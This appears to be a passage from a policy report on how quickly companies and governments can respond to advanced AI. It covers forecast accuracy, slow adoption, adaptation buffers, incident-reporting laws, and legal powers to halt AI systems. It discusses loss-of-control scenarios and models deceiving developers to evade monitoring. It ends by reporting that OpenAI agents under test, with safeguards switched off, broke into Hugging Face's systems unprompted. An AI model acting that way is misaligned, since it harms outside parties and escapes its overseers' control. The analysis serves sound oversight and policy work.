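Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first year of the *AI 2027* scenario with what happened. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

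| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged the predictions within each category, such as revenue or compute, which gave combined figures between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which would otherwise dominate the result.

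They were also grading their own work. They published their data, which lets others check it, and disclosed that the graph of time horizons originally published with the scenario didn't match their own forecasting model. Measured against that graph, AI's time horizon at an 80% success rate had grown at 0.66 times the predicted pace, but against a corrected curve the figure was 1.04. The scenario therefore looks much too fast or almost exactly right depending on which curve is used.

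If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that happens during 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, which would put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Institutions would then have about two years to respond to events that take one year in the scenario.

The grade covers only 2025, and some later predictions will be hard to check. A version of the scenario's timelines model implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, but METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Revenue is easier to track, and one of the graders later wrote in an exchange with Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

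The scenario's most important error about institutional response is the size of OpenBrain's lead. OpenBrain can slow down partly because its US rivals are months behind and the government can buy them out before they catch up. With several companies almost level, the one that stops first may lose its place within weeks, and a committee inside one company can't slow the others. Veld therefore gives OpenBrain two strong competitors that are only one month behind.

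None of the graded predictions tests how quickly a government or company responds to a warning. As a reader pointed out in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's article, no one can yet grade the claims about whether the models have the goals their developers intended.

Daniel Kokotajlo has one earlier success in predicting government action. According to the AI Futures Project, a scenario he wrote in August 2021 anticipated the sweeping export controls on AI chips that the United States imposed in October 2022. This is some evidence that a careful writer can foresee what governments will do. But the controls were a trade measure that officials could take under existing powers, so the prediction is of little use in judging how ten people would vote on shutting down their country's most valuable AI.

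## What could narrow the gap: slow adoption, time to adapt and faster institutions

Most earlier technologies spread far more slowly than AI does in written scenarios, where a new capability often changes the world within months. Many kinds of harm begin only once people use a technology widely. Defenders may also get a dangerous capability before attackers do, and institutions could use AI to speed up their own work. Each of these would make the gap smaller than it appears from growth curves, though not for every risk.

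### Slow adoption

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use those methods) and diffusion (the spread of those products through society). Diffusion can require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. A time horizon measures only what the methods can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if capabilities keep improving quickly.

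Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little to raise measured productivity. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Where mistakes are dangerous, people have adopted AI even more cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool, which Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool partly relied on doctors having spotted the sepsis first.

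Headline figures can also exaggerate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day, according to a September 2025 post by Narayanan and Kapoor in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

These figures are too old to show how fast adoption is now. Hours of use may also be a poor measure of AI agents, which can work for a long time while their user does something else. The "thinking" example partly undercuts the argument, because use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. A single product update removed that barrier, but updates can't make the organisational changes that adoption requires in places such as hospitals.

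*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by Kapoor and Narayanan, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson disagrees with them about safety but agrees that AI's effects on employment are slow, citing average economic growth, US unemployment below 5% and rising wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable.

### Risks that don't wait for adoption

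Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers don't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Hospitals often do, even to install better defences, so slow adoption can widen the gap for cyberattacks.

An AI company can use a model for its own research before any customer adopts it, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Adoption is also unusually easy there, since the company owns the model and employs people who know how to use it. Slow adoption by banks and hospitals wouldn't prevent AI systems from escaping human control while doing AI research.

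Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about control. They say organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. A company can also limit the system's access, monitor it and make its actions reversible. These precautions would help even if the system had the wrong goals. But a good record is weak evidence of safety if a model behaves well only until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings.

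They also admit in a footnote to the newsletter post that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which is the development that makes the fast scenarios fast.

### How long an adaptation buffer lasts

For misuse, the time available to adapt depends on how soon attackers can get a capability that only leading companies have at first. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She starts by observing that training the best model costs more every year, but the cost of matching what an older model could do falls quickly.

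Restrictions on a fixed capability therefore get harder to enforce. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites two estimates that allow a rough calculation. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by about two-thirds each year, while the amount used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold. The first column below is for a follower whose computing power never grows, and the second is for one whose computing power grows as fast as the leader's.

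| Follower's computing power, compared with the leader's at the start | Delay if it stays constant | Delay if it grows 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 11 months |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 1.8 years |

The calculation assumes that followers learn the leader's methods as they improve, and both growth rates are uncertain. It also covers only people who train their own models. Most criminals would download a model with published weights (an open-weight model), so they would have to wait only until the first capable developer released one.

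Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the frontier and publicly available AI at a few months at most in 2026. Toner earlier described a lag of "months or years" before open equivalents appear, and a couple of years before a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a laptop with a good gaming chip. Her second figure is longer partly because running on a laptop is a harder test than being openly available. A criminal can also rent computing power instead of running the model at home.

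Toner counts the buffer from when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. Developers can therefore lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, and researchers can lengthen it by giving earlier warning, for example by testing how much AI helps people trying to make a biological weapon. When OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

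### What to do with the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. It recommends adaptation alongside restrictions, because restrictions also block beneficial uses and become less practical as more developers build advanced AI.

For biological threats, Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. For cyberattacks, they include helping power and water companies improve their defences and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She offers these as sketches, since she isn't an expert in either field.

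These projects can easily take longer than the buffer. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Toner doesn't expect her strategy to work if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful because defenders have coped with powerful hacking tools before. Software that tests programs automatically has for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download it. Defenders gained more from it than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. But for a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could take down major websites, so the transition could still be damaging even if defenders benefit more in the long run.

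### The Mythos Preview head start

In 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a head start. It had found that its model Claude Mythos Preview could discover serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April it announced that it would not release the model generally and would share it with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic said such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

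By 22 May, just over six weeks later, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. The first group therefore started eight weeks before the second.

The value of that head start depends on when attackers get an equally good model. If that took six months, the head start would have ended on 7 October. The first partners would have had all six months and the June group about four. Schools or town councils outside the project would have had no direct access to the model during that time. They could still benefit when a partner fixed software they use, if they installed the update.

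HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports results from partners. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure behind websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan of Firefox 148.

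Mozilla's figure of 271 counts flaws fixed, while the larger totals count flaws found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the slow part is now verifying so many flaws, reporting them to the right developers and fixing them, rather than finding them. AI has sped up discovery much more than these later stages, and a flaw remains dangerous until it is fixed, however early it was found.

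None of these numbers measures how many attacks the project prevented, and most come from organisations with an interest in its success. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the staff to defend themselves. Providing it would take money and coordination across many agencies, and they admit that the US federal government isn't known for doing this well.

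### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that institutions could face a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but the amount of thinking that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. They expect total research effort to surge, and progress to speed up this much, once AI does about as much research as people do. They think this is more likely than not to happen this century and may well begin within a decade.

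To show what that would mean, they imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. People land on the Moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a decision "quite different and filled with far more risks".

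If technological progress sped up tenfold, people would still need time to read, argue and learn. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century at its actual pace while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If human thought and politics sped up tenfold too, history would take the same course in a tenth of the time.

Official timetables cause further delay. In 2020 the key US meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine was almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one reason may have been a rule requiring the regulator to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Better analysis of the trial data wouldn't have shortened that notice period.

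The thought experiment assumes that factories, laboratories and users can keep up with the ideas, an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor reject. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, than in mathematics or computer science. Their claim about decisions is more convincing, since even one new weapon could leave leaders very little time to think.

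MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the idea that people can leave all of this to a trustworthy superintelligence. Treaties can take years to negotiate. Politicians and company heads usually serve terms of several years, so those in office when change speeds up may still be there when it matters most. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a signal that the acceleration has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, because each step might otherwise look too small to justify a response.

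Some deals are also possible only before anyone knows who will win. Two rivals with equal chances might both prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits to a gamble on winning everything, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to share.

### AI inside government

Governments could use AI to shorten their own response time. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI advisers that predict the effects of a policy and forecasting systems that earn trust through a public record. AI could also help inspectors check treaty compliance without exposing everything they see, and search for deals that human negotiators miss. Toner adds AI-assisted monitoring for disease outbreaks.

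As an invented example, suppose a new rule takes 12 months, with four for analysis and drafting, and eight for consultation, bargaining and votes. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the whole process still takes 8.4 months. If AI capability doubles every four months, this 30% saving roughly halves how much capability grows before the rule is finished, from eightfold to about fourfold. But speeding up analysis and drafting even more would save less than two more weeks.

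MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models available to the public. Governments can approve secure systems and train staff before an emergency. Drug regulators could also decide now what would persuade them to accept an AI simulation in place of an animal or human test, as Amodei suggests.

Officials also have to know when to believe an AI adviser. A model may flatter its users by agreeing with them, and politicians who choose human advisers for loyalty may ignore AI advice they dislike. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for a couple of months. That suggests AI can correct false beliefs, but a persuasive system could also spread them, and people who know this may stop listening even when the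 AI is right.

The problem is worse if the decision is about AI itself. A regulator that uses a company's model to judge whether the company's next model is safe depends on the honesty of both. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, two countries let their AIs negotiate a treaty, which is a good idea only if each AI really serves its own side.

Even excellent AI advice doesn't give a government the right to skip hearings and votes. Legislators need time to understand a law, even if AI can draft it in an hour. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about governments using emergency declarations and executive orders to avoid the legislative process. If only a few leaders have the best AI advisers, everyone else will also find it hard to check what those leaders are doing.

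### Which risks each argument covers

| Risk | Slow adoption | Adaptation buffer | Faster institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Gives workers and governments years to adjust | Little help, since employers can use the new models too | Can bring retraining and income support sooner |
| Errors by AI in hospitals or courts | Limits the damage while people find the faults | Little help, since no attacker is involved | Can set safety standards before wide use |
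| Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Little help, and may delay defences | Helps if defenders finish in time | Can fund defences and coordinate them |
| Loss of control inside an AI company | Little help | Little help, since the danger starts at the frontier | Helps only if officials can see inside the company and act quickly |
| A small group using AI to seize power | Little help | Little help if the group controls the best model | Helps mainly through safeguards already in place |

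Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case for slow adoption doesn't cover a government that rushes to use AI in weapons. Toner says her argument is about misuse and doesn't apply to loss of control. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of humans seizing power with AI's help to arrive before the danger of an AI takeover. Helping people who already control a company or an army is easier than taking over alone, so an AI could do it with less advanced abilities, before anyone has a superintelligent adviser to help prevent the seizure.

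## Emergency plans, reporting deadlines and powers to stop a system

Officials can respond to a dangerous model inside an AI company only if someone notices the danger and tells them, and only if they have the power to act. An emergency plan settles in advance who does what. Most plans move from detection to notification, assessment, decision, containment and recovery, in that order. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the steps people propose for AI closely match those in the US government's standard guidance for computer security incidents.

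The law sets no time limit for most of these steps. The table applies California's SB 53, as it appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), to an incident at a large AI developer.

| Step | Who acts | Under what power | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company | Its own safety framework, which it must publish and follow | None |
| Notification | The company | SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
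| Assessment | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53, which tells it to review companies' reports | None |
| Decision | The company | Its control over its own systems; SB 53 gives officials no power to order a halt | None |
| Containment | The company | Its safety framework | None |
| Recovery | The company | No rule on when a system may run again | None |

### Detection

A report for the research organisation RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Developers do most of the detection work themselves, by testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, and independent evaluators check only a little of this work. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can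 modify and run it without anyone monitoring them.

There is no agreed definition of the loss of control that everyone is supposed to detect. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares definitions from laws, company policies and research. The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include a system that deviates from its designers' rules, which could cover many everyday faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The bill's definition could cause constant false alarms, while under the report's definition officials might not declare an emergency until the easier responses had stopped working.

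Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of severity instead:

- A **deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- A **bounded loss of control** does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A **strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

They based these on 12 scenarios from the literature, which they plotted using economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. They warn that the boundaries aren't exact. Bounded loss of control matters most for emergency planning, because a company can probably deal with a deviation alone and no plan helps after extinction.

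Since detection is unreliable, Stix and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which uses of AI are high-stakes, such as running a power grid, and giving each system only the permissions its task requires. They expect companies and governments to keep putting more capable systems into riskier settings, until a single failure could cause a loss of control. Giving AI systems the right goals wouldn't entirely remove this danger, because they could still malfunction. The argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

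Employees may notice a problem that their company would rather not report. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where the public can also report incidents. The state must review reports from companies, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Reporting deadlines

The EU deadlines below come from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares China's rules with those elsewhere. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* is the source for New York's 72-hour rule, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) is the source for the state's 24-hour rule.

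| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Does it cover models used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days | The company discovers a critical safety incident | Yes |
| Same | 24 hours | The company discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Yes |
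| Same | 24 hours | The company discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, other limits for other harms | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | Less clear, because the AI Act's duties mostly attach to models on the EU market |

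The EU code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's binding obligations.

In California, an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use, and IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, lists the same requirement for New York. Large developers must also send each state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. If a company finds a danger just after sending a summary, officials may not hear of it for about three months, unless it also counts as an incident.

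SB 53 counts only four kinds of event as incidents, and three of them require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth kind can give an early warning. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law also covers this fourth kind.

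Outsiders may not know which companies have to report. SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and companies don't always publish that figure. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), xAI and OpenAI were the only developers publicly known to meet this threshold in late January 2026.

### Why faster reporting may not help much

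Detection is the weakest step, and reporting deadlines don't speed it up. Suppose a model starts deceiving its developer on 1 March and the staff discover this on 1 April. Under California's 15-day rule, the state might not hear until 16 April, 46 days after the deception began. New York's 72-hour rule would reduce this to 34 days, a 24-hour rule to 32, and immediate reporting to 31. Halving the time to discovery would save more time than replacing the 15-day rule with a 24-hour one.

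A reporting deadline that runs from discovery may also give a company a reason not to look too hard for incidents. New York's wording helps a little, because a company can't delay the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion that an incident occurred. But the deadline still doesn't start running until someone at the company learns the facts.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a way to get incidents reported earlier. Before releasing a model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. For example, the company might claim that its model can't help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. Evidence that it can would be an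 incident even if no attack had happened. The company would have to notify a government agency of an incident immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

Ortega's proposal borrows from US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, on the grounds that the worst accidents in these fields, and potentially in AI, could kill thousands of people within months. The nuclear rules also cover the time before operators notice a problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects plant operators to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of their instruments showing that a set danger level has been passed, and then to notify it within an hour. Operators can do this because engineers have agreed in advance which readings signal an emergency. Somani and colleagues found that AI companies have no such list.

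Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, though he notes that companies could in principle write such cases for internal models too. Without that extension, his 24-hour rule would not apply to a loss of control during AI research inside a company, where the most capable models are likely to be used first.

### Assessment

Officials who receive a report have to work out how serious the incident is. Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) point out in *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* that a major cyber incident can be hard to tell from a routine one early on. An AI incident is likely to raise the same problem, and officials may have less information to judge it by. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description and a note on internal use, but it doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services a right to examine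 the model.

Ortega would give a federal agency that access. Its investigators could test the model extensively, examine some of its internal workings and read the company's technical documents. The agency would need skilled staff for this, and would have to recruit them before an incident to be of any use within days of it.

California and New York can pass reports on to other authorities, but SB 53 neither requires California to do so nor sets a deadline. Before sharing a report, California must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Federal officials, who would probably lead a national response, might therefore learn of an incident late or not at all.

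Even well-informed officials need to know when an incident becomes an emergency, but Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for this in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. They recommend that companies set rules for escalating a problem and practise using them, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

### Who may order a stop

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats to national security, including a loss of control. It borrows from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, in which officials prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take or when they will come. RAND has since run exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play senior US officials meeting after an AI crisis to recommend a response. These exercises can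 help officials decide faster but don't give them any legal powers they lack.

The law professor Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, found that no US law or order written specifically for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. An executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of the most capable models and of AI agents but expressly does not authorise mandatory approval before release. The government used export controls when it forced Anthropic to suspend two models that month.

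The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a way to interrupt them, such as a stop button, and requires organisations that use such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence. The European Commission can also ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that refuses. That power concerns models on the market, so it may not help with a model the company has never released.

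Perez surveyed forty laws, codes and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could run again.

In his account, a law on stopping a machine has to settle four things: what people can physically stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. These are easy to settle for an escalator, since anyone can see the danger and press the stop button, but having a button doesn't guarantee that someone will use it. In February 2026, a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later.

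Other machines need more elaborate rules. Halting a chemical plant too suddenly can cause a leak, so the law relies on trained staff to shut it down in sequence. Stopping one train affects others on the line, so it requires coordination across the network. AI agents add two further problems. The model's developer, a cloud provider and the business using the agent may each control part of it, so an order to one of them may leave it running elsewhere. The agent may also act against the order.

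Perez also studied about 1,400 cases in a public database of AI incidents. Two language models from different companies classified them independently under rules he had fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, cases involving deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring mostly lacked the legal authority for one, while cases involving vehicles, robots or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means.

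The 80% figure is only a rough guide. If a company shuts a system down before it does damage, the case may never enter the database, so the true share of successful stops could be higher. Most of these incidents were also very unlike an emergency at a leading AI company. The results still suggest that a new legal power to stop a system would achieve little in some cases unless companies also had to maintain the means to carry out an order.

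Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop a system at every place where someone could halt it. He also wants a public emergency power over the infrastructure that AI runs on, and a right for authorities and independent evaluators to see the evidence. He recognises that stopping too much is also dangerous. Hospitals or businesses may depend on a service that is wrongly halted, and an official could use the power to punish a company or help its rival. One compromise would be to allow a short halt on weak evidence but require stronger evidence to extend it.

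### Containment

Some halts don't have to wait for an official. Gruetzemacher divides loss-of-control incidents by cause. Accidental ones arise from the way systems interact, for example when many AI agents act faster than people can supervise them. For these he recommends automatic halts like the stock market's circuit breakers. People debate the rule in advance, so nobody spends time deciding during the incident. Erroneous trades could set off the market pauses of 2010, so an automatic halt for AI would also need a quick way to restart after a false alarm.

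For adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately works against human control, Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each requiring approval from an authorised person. They range from steps that affect only the AI system concerned to shutting down critical infrastructure, and he would accept catastrophic side effects to prevent a worse outcome. Such decisions need legal authority at the level of national security, which a country would have to set up beforehand.

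Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and argues that the response should still work when both are poor, because some incidents may move faster than people can decide. This is reasonable for an automatic halt that is easy to reverse, but much harder to accept for the severe measures, such as cutting off a country's power. Officials would first need good evidence that an AI was acting deliberately, since a false alarm could itself kill people.

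He also wants governments to prepare for the side effects of a shutdown with backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity. Leaders might then act sooner, because a shutdown would do less damage. He considers these preparations easier to achieve politically than a pause in AI development. They would still cost money even in years when nothing went wrong, and governments often find such spending hard to defend.

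If an incident crosses borders, waiting for governments to agree could use up most of the time available to respond. The policy institute Chatham House suggests crisis procedures that international organisations can start by themselves. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its existing arrangements for coordinating in a financial crisis to shocks that AI causes.

### Deciding when a system may run again

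Ending a halt can be harder than starting one. Gruetzemacher argues that officials must remove the threat before they lift any restrictions, or the emergency may begin again. Somebody has to decide that the threat is gone, but Perez found almost nothing in the rules about this decision. In June, after Anthropic had blocked the safeguard bypass that prompted the order, the government restored access to the company's models in stages, a procedure that no AI law laid down.

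Aviation regulators have more experience. The stops that Perez cites include the US order that grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash and more than four months after its first. The regulator let it fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had changed the software and the regulator had approved new pilot training. The regulator grounded the aircraft as soon as it had enough evidence of danger, but it wanted thorough evidence of safety before lifting the order.

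A 20-month shutdown would be ruinous for an AI company if its rivals kept operating. If nobody could tell the company what evidence would get its model back online, it would also have a strong reason to fight the shutdown order, or to report the next incident as late as the law allows. Clear conditions for restarting could therefore speed up the earlier steps too.

### China's emergency system

Chinese officials are extending the country's general emergency system to AI. The Emergency Response Law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for warning signs, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as needing monitoring and prevention.

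In September 2025 TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated real-time monitoring of models' inputs and outputs. The shared scale could speed up assessment, which Western companies' frameworks don't yet make easy. But the guidelines are only recommendations. Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing AI rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and call the country's preparations for AI catastrophes underdeveloped.

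Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require frontier safety policies, which commit a developer in advance to specific protections if tests show that its model has crossed a danger threshold. Many leading AI companies elsewhere already have such policies. The policies cover only the first two phases, and Zhang and colleagues compare them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Requiring them would help with detection, because a company that must test its models at set intervals has to look for danger even when nothing has gone wrong. However, China's current rules on security assessments before release cover services for the public, so a model that a company uses only for its own research could still go untested.

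## How fast companies and governments responded in 2026

In 2026, companies usually began to contain a problem with their AI within hours or days of recognising it, but they often took weeks or months to recognise it. The laws that US politicians proposed in response were still unfinished in December. The evidence for this pattern comes from a handful of cases, most of them at OpenAI, and many of the dates come from OpenAI's own reports.

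### The June order against two Anthropic models

The year's fastest government response used existing powers. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a written order from the US Commerce Department to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. According to Fortune (2026), the company argued that it therefore had to shut both models off for everyone. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that one of the models was unavailable within hours. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed online.

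The law firm Greenberg Traurig says officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, records that the Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

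The order lasted 18 days, but how long officials took to respond is unknown because nobody outside the government knows when they first heard of the bypass. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the letter, which makes it hard to judge whether the evidence justified the order. Export controls let officials act the same day, but the order, though aimed at foreigners, also cut off American customers.

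### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity abilities broke, without being told to, into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

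- 13 July: Hugging Face cuts off the intruders' access, according to Philipp Dubach, who cites the company's timeline.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. It has already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
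- 19 July: A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Staff see no connection with Hugging Face.
- 20 July: Investigators at OpenAI find evidence that links the two cases. OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, tells Hugging Face and takes its first containment measures.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.
- 23 July: OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work involving the family of models that drove most of the attack. It has missed one version, which it finds and shuts down on 29 July.
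- 25 July: OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved.
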